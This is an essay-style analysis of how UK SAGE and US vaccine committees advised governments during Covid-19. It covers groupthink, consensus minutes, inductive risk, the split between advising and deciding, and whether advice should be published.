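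Agreement alone cannot show groupthink, since good evidence, shared error and political caution also produce agreement. The MPs also noted that many countries in Europe and North America had made the same mistake. That makes a shared cause, such as plans written for influenza, more likely than groupthink within one committee in London.

They had better evidence that the British system was closed to outsiders. Of the 87 people listed as attending at least one SAGE meeting, all but one came from British institutions. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, told MPs that he would have asked scientists on the front line in East Asia to describe what was coming. In April 2020 two Nobel laureates, Paul Nurse and Peter Ratcliffe, wrote to Hancock about people without symptoms who spread the virus. They waited until July for a substantive reply, which came from a correspondence clerk.

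Some people in government had doubts but did not act on them. Hancock said he suspected early on that people without symptoms were infectious. On 28 January SAGE had advised that testing such people would not be useful, although it also noted early signs that they were passing on the virus. Hancock had no hard evidence to set against this advice, and he told the MPs that he bitterly regretted not overruling it. Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, said he had been frightened of pushing for a change of plan in case he was wrong, because everyone was telling him that the alternative would be "five times worse in the winter".

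Cummings's fear shows how the prediction of a second peak discouraged people outside SAGE from objecting. But neither man describes wanting to keep the group happy. They were laymen who deferred to experts, which is usually sensible but may have led to deaths in this case.

Hallett uses the word "groupthink" cautiously. Her chapter on scientific advice treats it as a danger that a wider range of experts, including dissenters, would help to prevent. She also found that greater diversity might have helped SAGE challenge orthodox thinking. Pym reports that the Inquiry found caution about lockdown among SAGE's experts during the first wave, but that caution may have had causes other than groupthink.

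Shared error and political caution explain more of what went wrong in March 2020 than groupthink does. Old data and shared models account for the mistaken picture of the epidemic, and according to Edmunds's evidence, political caution accounts for much of the delay in studying a lockdown. There may have been some groupthink as well, but it would be hard to detect, because people who suppress their doubts leave little record of them, and SAGE's minutes left out most of the doubts that people did express.

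### What the consensus minutes left out

SAGE's minutes set out its consensus. Angela McLean, a SAGE participant who later succeeded Vallance as Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Inquiry that consensus was not the same as compromise. Whitty described SAGE's consensus as a central view of the science, with an indication of the range of opinion where necessary.

Modelling shows how the process could work well. When one team's estimate of the reproduction number differed from the rest, SPI-M-O asked why. Sometimes the team had used different data or assumptions. If the estimate still differed but was scientifically sound, the group took it into account when stating how certain its advice was. McLean said the modellers' mantra became "tell me why I am wrong", and GO-Science cites this habit as proof that there was no groupthink. The habit is good evidence that the modellers challenged one another's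 numbers, but weaker evidence that they questioned the choice of options to model.

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who took part in SPI-M-O, objected that SAGE and its sub-groups put too much weight on consensus. He argued that presenting ministers with only one view gives them too few options and steers them towards a particular decision. He also said that minutes reporting what was really a majority view could give "an impression of groupthink" even when the discussion had been lively.

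Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness but said that ministers had other ways to learn about disagreement. He and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the Prime Minister, and officials from many departments heard the debate as observers at SAGE. Hallett was only partly satisfied. A spoken briefing helps only the people present, and it was not clear to her that observers generally felt able to challenge the minutes.

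Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, gave a different defence of consensus. He said that if scientists presented a range of opinions to a Prime Minister with no scientific training, the Prime Minister would ask which one to believe. The decision would then rest on one adviser's opinion, without the testing that had gone into the agreed view.

Van-Tam's argument is a good one against giving ministers many separate opinions, but much weaker against adding two sentences to say that a minority disagreed and why. SPI-B did this when its members could not agree on whether to allow alcohol at large gatherings, and Rubin thought the paper had explained the different views. The Scottish and Welsh advisory groups also stated when they had not reached consensus.

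Hallett judged the consensus approach effective on balance and thought the delay of at most two days worthwhile. Recording every variation of opinion would have taken much longer. She nevertheless wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and what is causing the uncertainty.

### Ways to keep disagreement visible

SAGE already had a method for stating its confidence but used it only occasionally. In its minutes of 17 September 2020, it reported high confidence that infections were rising and moderate confidence that the epidemic was growing faster than its latest estimates suggested. It could also use a scale from British intelligence analysis that assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely" (roughly 55% to 75%). Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should have been more disciplined about such ratings from the beginning.

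Confidence ratings are easy to produce and help a busy minister, but they show only how confident the group is in its own judgement. On 13 March, SAGE thought a second peak in China was nearly certain, but a high rating would not have helped ministers judge whether suppression might still be worthwhile. A rating is more useful with a note on the evidence behind it, such as "all these estimates depend on data that are a week old". A minister could then see that several teams might agree because of a common error.

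Recording dissent takes a little more work, and the group has to decide which disagreements matter. A reasonable test is whether a minister who accepted the minority's view would act differently. By that test, the minutes should include a doubt about whether the public would tolerate a lockdown, but could often omit a dispute over the precise reproduction number.

Neither method helps if members have adjusted their views before anyone writes them down. Structured elicitation is meant to prevent this. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. A coordinator circulates the answers without names, and the experts revise their own before the group settles on a range.

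An experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) illustrates the problem with hearing others' answers too soon. They asked 144 students factual questions with numerical answers. When students could see one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident. But discussion can also improve estimates, especially when people exchange reasons, so it is best to collect private answers before the discussion. SAGE could have quickly collected a first round of answers by email before a meeting. This would have shown whether the experts were unanimous before the discussion or only after it, though it would not have made the data any newer.

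The MPs suggested borrowing "red teaming" from national security, where a separate group is assigned to attack a plan. Janis had also recommended appointing a devil's advocate, but Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people playing this role stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed. This suggests that SAGE would do better with a red team of modellers who have real doubts than with a participant assigned to object. The red team would need access to the same data as the people it was checking, and many of SPI-M-O's smaller teams lacked that access in March 2020.

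A red team could also look for missing options. Ratings and private estimates cover only the options that somebody asks about. In early March 2020, a red team might have asked what would happen if Britain copied Italy's measures. Ministers could have rejected the answer, but they would have had it before mid-March.

### Competing experts and the meeting of 20 September

Koppl, an American economist, would go further than using a red team. He argues that experts are more likely to give bad advice when they have a monopoly, and when they come from only one or a few disciplines. He says governments can imitate a competitive market by organising their scientific advice to produce several perspectives from several disciplines. He applies this argument to SAGE.

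SAGE fits part of the description. The BBC reports that infectious disease specialists dominated it, and that government had no formal way to assess harm to mental health or education alongside the harm from the virus. There is also a statistical case for having teams that do not all depend on the same model, because independent errors partly cancel out. But SPI-M-O already had several competing teams, and other modellers judged their work. If rival groups reported directly to ministers, ministers would have to judge the work themselves, and they often struggled with the science. A minister may have to choose between two forecasts weeks before anyone can see which was right, and will be tempted to choose the more convenient one.

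Michie and colleagues prefer the example of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, is open about its members' disagreements and publishes how each member voted. This works partly because the members make the decision themselves, so a split vote still produces an interest rate. If SAGE were split, ministers would have to decide how to respond.

Boris Johnson heard competing advice on 20 September 2020, when infections were rising and SAGE's scientists were recommending a short lockdown. Cummings told MPs that the meeting was meant to let the Prime Minister hear both sides. Edmunds argued for another lockdown, and two Oxford professors, Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, argued against it. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, also took part. According to Cummings, the meeting did not persuade Johnson that the country needed another national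 lockdown. Gupta and Heneghan later wrote to the committees that some of Cummings's account of their presentation was wrong.

Johnson also had other contact with scientists outside SAGE besides the meeting. Heneghan had been attending Cabinet Office discussions since as early as April, and he continued to talk to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November, the day after Johnson announced the second lockdown. By the autumn, the Prime Minister had heard a serious challenge to the scientific consensus, and he still took six weeks to settle on a lockdown.

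Blaming the dissenters for that delay would be unfair. Johnson had other reasons to hesitate, including warnings from the Treasury, and Whitty himself told MPs in November that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the benefits of a circuit breaker. But the meeting illustrates the difficulty with Koppl's proposal, because Johnson had to judge a technical dispute that SAGE's scientists and their critics had not settled.

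Competition would have been more useful if both sides had first answered the same questions in writing. Each could have forecast hospital admissions four weeks ahead, with and without a lockdown, and named the result that would change its mind. By mid-October, Johnson would then have had some evidence about whose forecasts to trust.

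## The line between advising and deciding

Boris Johnson heard from scientists with opposing views in September 2020, but the decision about a lockdown was his. "Science advisers advise and ministers decide," Vallance wrote in his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. He also quoted Robert May, a former Chief Scientific Adviser, who said in 2014 that science must provide "the evidence, not the answer". This rule keeps ministers answerable to voters for choices that weigh deaths against jobs and schooling, and it lets scientists report unwelcome findings without having to defend a policy.

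The rule works only if scientists can state facts without making value judgements, and if ministers set the goals and take responsibility for the result. None of these conditions fully held during the pandemic.

### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. Most people would want much stronger evidence that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound. Philosophers call the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence "inductive risk".

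An invented example makes the point clearer. Suppose a town's water may be contaminated, and its scientific adviser puts the probability at 20%. Telling everyone to boil their water would cost £1 million and prevent all the illness. If the water is contaminated and nobody warns the public, the illness will cost £10 million. The expected cost of doing nothing is 20% of £10 million, or £2 million, so the council should issue the warning. In general, it should act if:

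probability of contamination > cost of acting ÷ harm prevented

The threshold for the warning is a probability of 10%. Shutting off the supply and bringing in water by lorry would cost £6 million, so a council with only that option should not use it unless the probability exceeds 60%.

Suppose the council asks only whether the water is contaminated. With a 20% chance of contamination, the adviser might reply that there are no good grounds for thinking so. The council would then issue no warning and lose an extra £1 million on average, even though the reply sounds purely scientific. To give a useful yes or no, the adviser would need to know what the council could do and how much it valued people's health. If the council considered the illness twice as serious, the threshold for a warning would fall to 5% on the same evidence.

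Waiting for better evidence has a cost too. Suppose a laboratory can establish in two days whether the water is contaminated, by which time half of any harm will have occurred. If it is contaminated, the town will suffer £5 million of illness and still have to pay £1 million for a late warning. There is a 20% chance of this, so waiting costs £1.2 million on average, compared with £1 million for a warning now. If only a fifth of the harm occurred in those two days, waiting would cost £0.6 million on average and be the better choice.

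SAGE gave ministers an answer of this kind on 5 March 2020, when it said it saw no scientific grounds to move away from containment. The answer did not include how likely it was that containment had already failed, or how likely failure would have to be for SAGE to change its advice.

### Reporting probabilities instead

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis may matter to many decisions. Someone deciding whether to give a vaccine to children needs more assurance that it is safe than someone deciding whether to give it to animals, so no single verdict would suit both. In the example of the water supply, the adviser would report a probability of 20%, and the council, the hospital and the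 local brewery could each apply their own threshold for acting.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has already accepted the hypothesis that 20% is the right figure. Jeffrey can reasonably answer that holding a degree of belief is different from declaring something true. But scientists also make many choices before they reach a probability. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science who revived the debate in 2000, described how pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the pollutant dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as cancer makes regulators more likely to ban a harmless dose, while leaving it out makes them more likely to allow a dangerous one.

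In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that scientists may use their values to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but never as a substitute for evidence. For example, an adviser may demand more tests before calling the water safe, but the harm a warning would do to local shops is not a reason to call it safe.

In March 2020, SAGE's modellers had to decide how much weight to give late and incomplete data on the epidemic's doubling time. The choice was technical, but the two possible errors were not equally harmful. If the modellers underestimated the epidemic's growth, hospitals might fill before ministers acted, whereas an overestimate might lead ministers to impose restrictions a few days before they were needed.

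Advisers make another choice when they turn a probability into words, as the philosopher Katie Steele pointed out in 2012. On the intelligence analysts' scale, "likely" ends at 75% and "highly likely" starts at 80%. An adviser whose estimate is 78% has to round up or down, and may consider the consequences when choosing.

Jeffrey's approach also depends on ministers who can use probabilities. Hallett quotes Vallance's evening notes from 2020, where he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand" and, in July, that he "just couldn't get" doubling times. Johnson once mistook a probability for a percentage in a newspaper article, a factor of 100 error, and Vallance and Dominic Cummings corrected him. Vallance did not think Johnson was unusual, and said leaders in many countries had trouble with exponential growth. He also thought it would harm government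 if politicians became afraid to ask basic questions.

SAGE came close to Jeffrey's ideal in its advice on social distancing. On 4 June 2020 it reported that standing one metre from another person carried 2 to 10 times the risk of standing two metres away, and that two metres was not an absolute rule because the risk varied continuously with distance. Ministers replaced the two-metre rule with "one metre plus" that month, and the government's guidance referred to the severe economic costs of keeping people further apart. Vallance remembered the economic arguments as forceful. Everyone could distinguish the scientists' estimate from the politicians' decision. But SAGE also continued to advise keeping at least two metres apart "where possible", which assumes that avoiding infection is worth some inconvenience.

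Because of inductive risk, advisers cannot completely separate facts from values, but it is still useful to try. They can report a range, explain which errors they tried hardest to avoid, and identify the result that would change their minds. A minister can then set the threshold for acting instead of unknowingly adopting the advisers' threshold.

### Who sets the threshold

During the pandemic, ministers and scientists sometimes wanted different amounts of evidence. Some ministers were keen to use several drugs that looked promising on little more than anecdote. Vallance and Whitty insisted on proper clinical trials, and they also resisted pressure to give vitamin D supplements to the whole population. Strictly speaking, whether to risk giving people a useless drug is a question of values, so ministers could have claimed the decision. The advisers were probably right to insist, because an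 ineffective drug can harm patients, and using it widely makes it harder to find out which drugs work. Ministers accepted the argument, so the advisers did not have to overstep their role.

The demand for evidence had the opposite effect on restrictions in early 2020. In *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, the Cardiff University sociologist Evans (2021) compared the minutes of SAGE's first 18 meetings on the virus with what ministers announced at ten press conferences and briefings. Evans argues that both scientists and politicians set the standard for usable knowledge so high that early action became impossible, because the data needed to meet it could not arrive in time.

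He distinguishes claims that stay close to the data from claims that go well beyond them. A count of confirmed cases is safe to report but of little use to a minister. A claim about how the virus will spread through different age groups is far more useful, but it relies on more assumptions. Scientists normally test such claims for a long time before accepting them. In an emergency, advisers may have to offer the useful claim while it is still uncertain.

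Evans nevertheless defends the distinction between technical and political work. Many of his colleagues in the sociology of science reject it because experts' values affect their judgements. Evans replies that the two kinds of work have different purposes and standards, even when the same people do both. In his view, people doing technical work should try to act scientifically and keep explicit political preferences out of their conclusions, while political work should follow democratic principles. He expects both to go on at the same time, and neither has to come first.

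This defends Vallance's rule better than the claim that science contains no values, and it explains why a scientist can make value judgements about evidence without being entitled to choose the policy. Evans thinks ministers had access to most of what they needed to know about the limits of the science, and that the failure was mainly political. But he interviewed nobody, so he can show what reached the minutes but not how well ministers understood it. His finding that scientists also set the bar too high suggests they share some responsibility.

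### Offering options without choosing

Advisers can set out options for ministers without recommending one. Pielke calls an adviser who presents a range of options an "honest broker", and one who argues for a single course of action an advocate. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he also described a science arbiter, who answers factual questions but offers no options. He thinks any of these roles can be legitimate. He says governments seldom told advisers which role they wanted during the pandemic, and he recommends settling this in clear terms of reference.

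SAGE mostly behaved as an arbiter. In April 2021 its behavioural sub-group, SPI-B, brought it a draft paper on how to sustain the behaviours that reduce transmission. The draft included a section of policy options, which was missing from the version published later that month. Vallance did not remember who had decided to remove it but thought the removal was appropriate. He said SAGE and its sub-groups should not propose policies, and that ministers' officials often received papers less well when the papers did so.

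Hallett takes a slightly different view. She wants future advisory bodies to give decision-makers a range of options, with advice on each, and says that this is not the same as making policy. Her approach is better suited to an emergency because ministers cannot properly weigh an option that advisers have left out, as the late modelling of lockdowns showed.

Even listing options requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which to include and in what order. On 9 July 2020, SAGE advised that there was a strong case for reopening schools before other establishments, given the benefits to children's health and education. This was sensible, but closer to advocacy than to a list of options. If reopening everything would make the epidemic grow, something else had to stay closed, and Vallance thought it was the politicians' job to decide what.

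### Questions that advisers could not answer

In practice, ministers often did not set goals clearly enough for advisers to work towards them. The government puts questions to SAGE through commissions, which are formal requests for advice. At first most came from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the officials who supported COBR, but the Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office took over from May 2020.

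Requests for advice were sometimes too vague and sometimes too detailed. James Rubin told the Inquiry that early requests to SPI-B were occasionally unclear, and Peter Horby said that Public Health England sometimes asked NERVTAG questions that were too broad. According to Hallett, requests to model very specific policies "overwhelmed" SPI-M-O's modellers, and Vallance said that the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support. SAGE gave no specific advice on the "rule of six", for example, and Vallance doubted that anyone could have modelled the difference between a limit of six people and a limit of eight.

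Bad questions also delayed the work, because advisers had to ask officials what they meant and agree on new wording before they could start. Catherine Noakes recalled requests to her engineering group, often from the Cabinet Office, with "almost impossible timescales". Whitty thought a central clearing house, where senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests together, would have helped from the beginning. In the summer of 2020, officials introduced a system for sorting and tracking requests. From December, the head of the taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

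Better wording could not make up for a missing objective. When Robert Hoyle, head of science at the Welsh Government's science office, asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was, the answer was essentially to reduce harm. An adviser cannot use that aim to decide whether to recommend closing schools, because closing them reduces one kind of harm and increases another.

Long Covid, the symptoms that can last for months after an infection, is another example. The government's overall aims concerned pressure on the NHS. Vallance said that if ministers had also wanted to minimise infections to prevent lasting illness, advisory groups could have shifted their work to support that goal. An objective based on hospital beds can make a level of infection seem tolerable even if it leaves many people ill at home.

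Ministers had some excuse for being vague about their goals. They needed scientific advice on which goals were achievable before they could sensibly choose one, and a minister who named an acceptable number of deaths would have faced an outcry. But advisers can work with several possible goals at once. In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, SAGE advised that measures for the whole population would work better than protecting vulnerable groups if the aim was to reduce hospital admissions overall. Because SAGE had stated the aim, a minister with a different one could see that the advice might not apply.

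Advisers can also offer advice without being asked. SPI-M-O generated much of its own work. The Scottish advisory group gave about 80% of its advice in response to requests from the Scottish Government, according to its chair, Andrew Morris, but it also volunteered advice on eight occasions. Volunteering advice helps when ministers do not know what to ask. It is also compatible with Vallance's rule, since ministers remain free to reject the advice.

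### Scenarios taken for forecasts

A forecast estimates what will happen, such as next week's hospital admissions. A scenario estimates what would happen under stated conditions, such as admissions in two months if the government imposed no new restrictions. Hallett found that ministers did not understand this difference, although SPI-M-O wrote explanatory papers for them and lent two of its modellers to the taskforce part-time.

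On 21 September 2020, Vallance and Whitty showed the public a graph of what would happen if cases doubled every seven days. About 3,000 cases a day in mid-September would become roughly 50,000 by 13 October, and Vallance said that more than 200 deaths a day might follow by mid-November. He stressed that the graph was not a prediction. When laboratories reported only about 17,000 cases on 13 October, critics accused him of scaremongering. Cases had not doubled every week, partly because people and governments had reacted. But by mid-November, about 400 people a day were dying, twice his figure.

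When Boris Johnson announced the second lockdown on 31 October 2020, the slides at his press conference included a scenario with up to 4,000 deaths a day if the government took no further action. Deaths peaked at close to 1,500 a day in January 2021, after further restrictions and the arrival of a more transmissible variant. The lower peak doesn't show whether the scenario was right, because the scenario assumed no further action.

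The critics nevertheless had a good argument about the slide. Carl Heneghan and others pointed out that the scenario was several weeks old and implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the real number was around 200. Officials could have checked it against recent data before showing it to the country. Modellers then took much of the blame. According to Hallett, Neil Ferguson said people portrayed them as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

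Hallett recommends having a training module on modelling for ministers and officials ready at the start of an emergency. Training would help, and so would a simple rule for slides. Every scenario should state its conditions in the title and give a date by which somebody must compare it with the data. Ministers who want to know what is likely to happen should ask for a forecast, and accept that it will rarely extend more than a few weeks ahead.

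### "Following the science"

Ministers are supposed to be responsible for their decisions, but in spring 2020 they often seemed to hand that responsibility to the scientists. Between 17 March and 17 April, the UK government used some form of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of its 30 press conferences. It kept using the phrase even though Johnson, by his own account to the Inquiry, had seen its limits as early as 28 February, after a talk with Whitty. He said this was because many of the decisions would involve moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve.

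The phrase had defenders. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, did not think it put too much responsibility on scientists, because politicians considered their advice and then decided. Jason Leitch, the Scottish Government's national clinical director, said that it had been true. Arlene Foster, then First Minister of Northern Ireland, called it "a comfort blanket for society", a way of showing that the government was acting rationally. That reassurance may have encouraged people to comply in the first weeks of the epidemic.

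But science could not determine how ministers should weigh school closures against infections among teachers. The phrase also suggested that scientists had one settled view, so changes in the evidence looked like errors or U-turns. Alex Thomas, an expert on government who gave evidence to the Inquiry, said ministers used it as a "shield" for unpopular decisions. Vallance thought it "elided the advice with the policy". Angela McLean noted that scientific advisers stood beside ministers at press conferences, while nobody represented economic or other advice.

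On 21 September 2020, Vallance and Whitty held a press conference without a minister because Downing Street's communications team had asked them to. Vallance said nobody gave them a clear reason. That same day, SAGE urged ministers to consider a circuit-breaker lockdown, which Johnson did not adopt. The public therefore heard the alarming evidence from two officials who could not announce a policy or explain why there was none.

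Hallett prefers "informed by the science", which is close to the wording Mark Drakeford tried to use as First Minister of Wales. The UK Government now writes of decisions "informed by the scientific evidence". The new wording is more accurate, but a minister could hide behind it almost as easily. Pielke makes a more demanding suggestion, that leaders tell the public what advice they received and why they did or did not follow it.

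### Eat Out to Help Out

Ministers can also take full responsibility for a decision without involving the scientists. Eat Out to Help Out was a British subsidy that paid half the price of restaurant meals, up to £10 a person, from Monday to Wednesday in August 2020. The Treasury and the tax authority designed it in May and June, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The Eat Out To Help Out Scheme and VAT Relief For Hospitality* (2026). Treasury ministers feared mass unemployment after the first lockdown, and the scheme accompanied a tax cut for the hospitality industry.

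Nobody asked SAGE about the Eat Out to Help Out scheme, and its name appears in none of SAGE's minutes. The BBC reported that Vallance and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, both said they learned of it on the day it was announced. Whitty reportedly called it "eat out to help out the virus". The Inquiry found that ministers had devised it "in the absence of any scientific advice".

The Treasury's defence is that restaurants had to follow "Covid-Secure" rules, which the government had developed with health and scientific experts. Those rules covered how restaurants could open more safely, but not whether the government should pay people to eat in them. Vallance thought ministers must have understood the risk anyway, because SAGE had told them repeatedly that the virus spreads when people from different households meet indoors. He said the scheme was inconsistent with suppressing infections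 and its effect was "entirely predictable", but he declined to call it the wrong policy, since that was for politicians to judge.

SAGE could not separate the scheme's effect from that of lifting other restrictions that summer. Fetzer (2021), in *Subsidising the Spread of COVID-19*, found that areas where more people used the discount had more new clusters of infection within a week of its start than areas where fewer did. Growth slowed there within two weeks of its end. Because busy areas may differ from quiet ones in other ways, he also looked at rainfall. Places where it rained at lunch or dinner time on discount days had fewer infections afterwards, but rain at other hours or on other days made no such difference. Since rainfall does not depend on how careful people are, this is fairly strong evidence that the scheme spread the virus.

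The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version of Fetzer's paper attributed between 8% and 17% of new clusters during the period to the scheme. That would make it a contributor to the second wave but far from its main cause. Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, insisted that the scheme did not cause the wave, which is consistent with that estimate, and said that it had prevented devastating job losses. Restaurant bookings on discount days rose by more than half from the previous August, but bookings do not show how many jobs would have disappeared without the subsidy.

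Ministers could reasonably have accepted some extra infections to save jobs. But because they didn't commission advice from SAGE, they had no estimate of how many to expect, and no transmission expert had the chance to suggest a safer version, such as a discount for takeaways or outdoor tables. Vallance's rule gives ministers the right to decide, but they should also be required to ask for advice first. SAGE could have answered in a few days, and the Treasury had spent about two months designing the scheme.

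### The American booster decisions of 2021

Vallance's rule also depends on advisers and decision-makers being different people. In Northern Ireland, Michael McBride, the Chief Medical Officer, advised ministers while helping to manage the health department and its policies. He told the Inquiry that it was like "trying to wear two hats". Hallett's Recommendation 1 would make the post an independent advisory role without managerial duties in the department.

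In the United States, scientists hold many of the decision-making posts. Rochelle Walensky, an infectious disease physician, became director of the CDC in January 2021, and ACIP, the agency's vaccine committee, advised her. On 18 August 2021, she joined Janet Woodcock, the acting head of the FDA, and other senior health officials in announcing a plan for COVID-19 boosters. Starting in the week of 20 September, all adults who had received the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine could get a third dose eight months after their second. The plan was subject to reviews that the FDA and ACIP had not yet completed.

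The White House had reason to plan early because the Delta variant was spreading, protection against infection was fading, and states and pharmacies needed time to prepare. But naming a date and including every adult made it harder for the reviewers to reach a different conclusion. Two senior FDA vaccine officials, Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, announced their departures at the end of August. In September they and other scientists argued in *The Lancet* that the evidence did not yet support boosters for the general population.

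The two committees then voted on narrower groups, as the table shows.

| Date in 2021 | Committee | Who would get a booster | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | VRBPAC | Everyone aged 16 and over | 2–16 |
| 17 September | VRBPAC | People aged 65 and over or at high risk of severe disease | 18–0 |
| 23 September | ACIP | People aged 65 and over and residents of long-term care | 15–0 |
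| 23 September | ACIP | People aged 18 to 49 with certain medical conditions | 9–6 |
| 23 September | ACIP | People aged 18 to 64 at risk through their work or institution | 6–9 |

Members of VRBPAC, the FDA's committee, wanted more data on younger people, especially on myocarditis, a rare inflammation of the heart that mostly affected young men after vaccination. But in an informal poll they supported including health workers and others with a high risk of exposure, and the FDA's authorisation of 22 September covered these groups. ACIP's members were more doubtful the next day. Several thought the category was so broad that it would include almost any adult, and that two doses still protected healthy workers well against severe disease.

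Walensky overruled ACIP on the workers that night and accepted its other recommendations. She argued that officials in a pandemic have to act under uncertainty, and her decision brought the CDC into line with the FDA. Critics thought she was rescuing the White House plan. But her decision was a fair example of how advising and deciding should work, because the committee had voted in public, she disagreed openly, and everyone knew whom to hold responsible.

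The disagreement was partly about goals. Most young nurses did not need a booster to prevent severe illness, but the case for giving them one was much stronger if the programme was also meant to prevent mild infections that kept them off work. Nobody had settled this before the committee met, so its members were voting on the purpose of the programme as well as on the evidence.

On 19 November the FDA authorised Pfizer and Moderna boosters for all adults without convening VRBPAC, which had rejected a similar proposal for Pfizer's vaccine two months earlier. The agency said that the committee had already discussed boosters and that the new requests raised no questions that needed its advice. By then the FDA had better evidence, including a Pfizer trial of about 10,000 people, and several states had begun offering boosters to all adults on their own authority. ACIP met the same day and voted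 11 to 0 in support of the change.

The FDA bypassed VRBPAC again when it extended Pfizer boosters to 16- and 17-year-olds in December 2021 and to children aged 12 to 15 in January 2022. None of this broke the rule that advisers only advise, since the agency had no duty to consult the committee each time. But the new evidence was a good reason to consult it again. When an agency stops consulting a panel that has recently disagreed with it, outsiders cannot tell whether it is saving time or avoiding another refusal.

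### When advice has legal force

ACIP is an advisory committee, but Congress has attached legal consequences to its advice. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private health insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends without charging the patient. Under federal rules, a recommendation takes effect once the CDC director adopts it. Insurers normally have at least a year to comply, but for COVID-19 vaccines Congress shortened this to 15 working days. A later law extended free coverage of recommended vaccines to adults on Medicare's drug plans.

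ACIP has even more direct power over Vaccines for Children, a federal programme that supplies free vaccines to about half of American children. The law requires the health secretary to use the committee's list of vaccines, so a vote on that list determines what the government will buy.

These laws spare patients from waiting while each insurer studies the evidence. They also put financial pressure on scientific judgements. A committee member who thinks that a vaccine offers a small benefit to a few people may vote for it so that those people can afford it, or against it because everyone's premiums will pay for it. The law refers to ACIP's recommendations, so it is less clear what insurers must cover when the director recommends a vaccine for a group after the committee has voted against doing so, as Walensky did.

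The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, decided on 27 June 2025. The case concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of outside experts. Insurers must cover the panel's highest-rated recommendations, such as cancer screening, without charge. Braidwood, a Christian-owned business in Texas, objected to covering drugs that prevent HIV infection. It argued that the panel's members held so much power that the Constitution required the president to appoint them with the Senate's approval.

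The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. In the majority opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh remarked that a panel that can issue binding recommendations is no longer just an advisory committee. The panel's members were inferior officers of the United States, whom the health secretary could lawfully appoint. They were inferior officers mainly because the secretary supervised them. He could remove them at will, and he could review and block their recommendations before they took effect.

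The Court's reasoning creates a difficulty for any expert panel with legal power. The law that set up the task force calls for its recommendations to be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure, yet the Court upheld the panel because a political appointee could control it. The ruling did not concern ACIP, whose advice already needs the CDC director's approval before it binds insurers. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary named in the case, had dismissed all 17 members of ACIP earlier that month. When a panel's advice determines what insurers must pay for, a secretary who wants a different result has a reason to replace the panel as well as reject its advice.

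## Publishing advice during an emergency

When Rochelle Walensky overruled ACIP on boosters in September 2021, anyone who had watched the committee's webcast knew which advice she was rejecting. In March 2020, the British public could not compare ministers' decisions with SAGE's advice. Ministers said they were following the science, but the government did not release SAGE's minutes until more than two months after the lockdown began.

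A government can publish four things about the advice it receives, and it can release some of them without the others.

| What the government publishes | What outsiders can do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the advisers | Look for missing expertise and conflicts of interest | Strangers may abuse or lobby the advisers |
| Evidence papers | Check the data, methods and computer code | Readers may take a draft or a scenario for a settled finding |
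| Minutes | Learn what the group concluded, and when | Ministers come under pressure before they have decided, and experts may speak less freely |
| The use made of the advice | Judge the reasons for following or rejecting it | Officials may put less in writing |

### From secrecy to routine release

In 2011, long before the pandemic, a Commons committee called SAGE's workings "unnecessarily secretive", as Research Professional News noted in *Concerns over lack of transparency in UK science advice during emergencies*.

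The government published the first SAGE papers on 20 March 2020, three days before the lockdown, and a second set on 30 March. The first set was misleading. SAGE had considered work from several teams, but according to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, the set listed only one report, by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, under the heading for modelling of specific interventions. Journalists were already reporting that this one study had made the government change course.

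On 4 April, Vallance told the committee's chair, Greg Clark, that the names and minutes would be published only once SAGE had stopped meeting about the virus. His letter, *Composition of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and subgroups* (2020), gave the dates of SAGE's meetings, the size of each expert group and the disciplines involved. Vallance and Whitty (2020) wrote to Clark again on 23 April and promised to release batches of papers about once a month.

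The next day, the *Guardian* revealed that Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, had attended SAGE, and printed the names of 23 attendees, according to The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020). Dominic Raab, standing in for Boris Johnson, still refused to release the official list, saying that doing so might expose advisers to "pressure" and "undue influence", according to Civil Service World's *Calls to publish SAGE attendee list rejected amid row over Cummings's role*. But on 27 April Vallance told journalists that the emergency had gone on so long that he was now "in favour of getting the names out", as Research Professional News reported in *Questions mount about openness and political influence over crucial science advisory group*.

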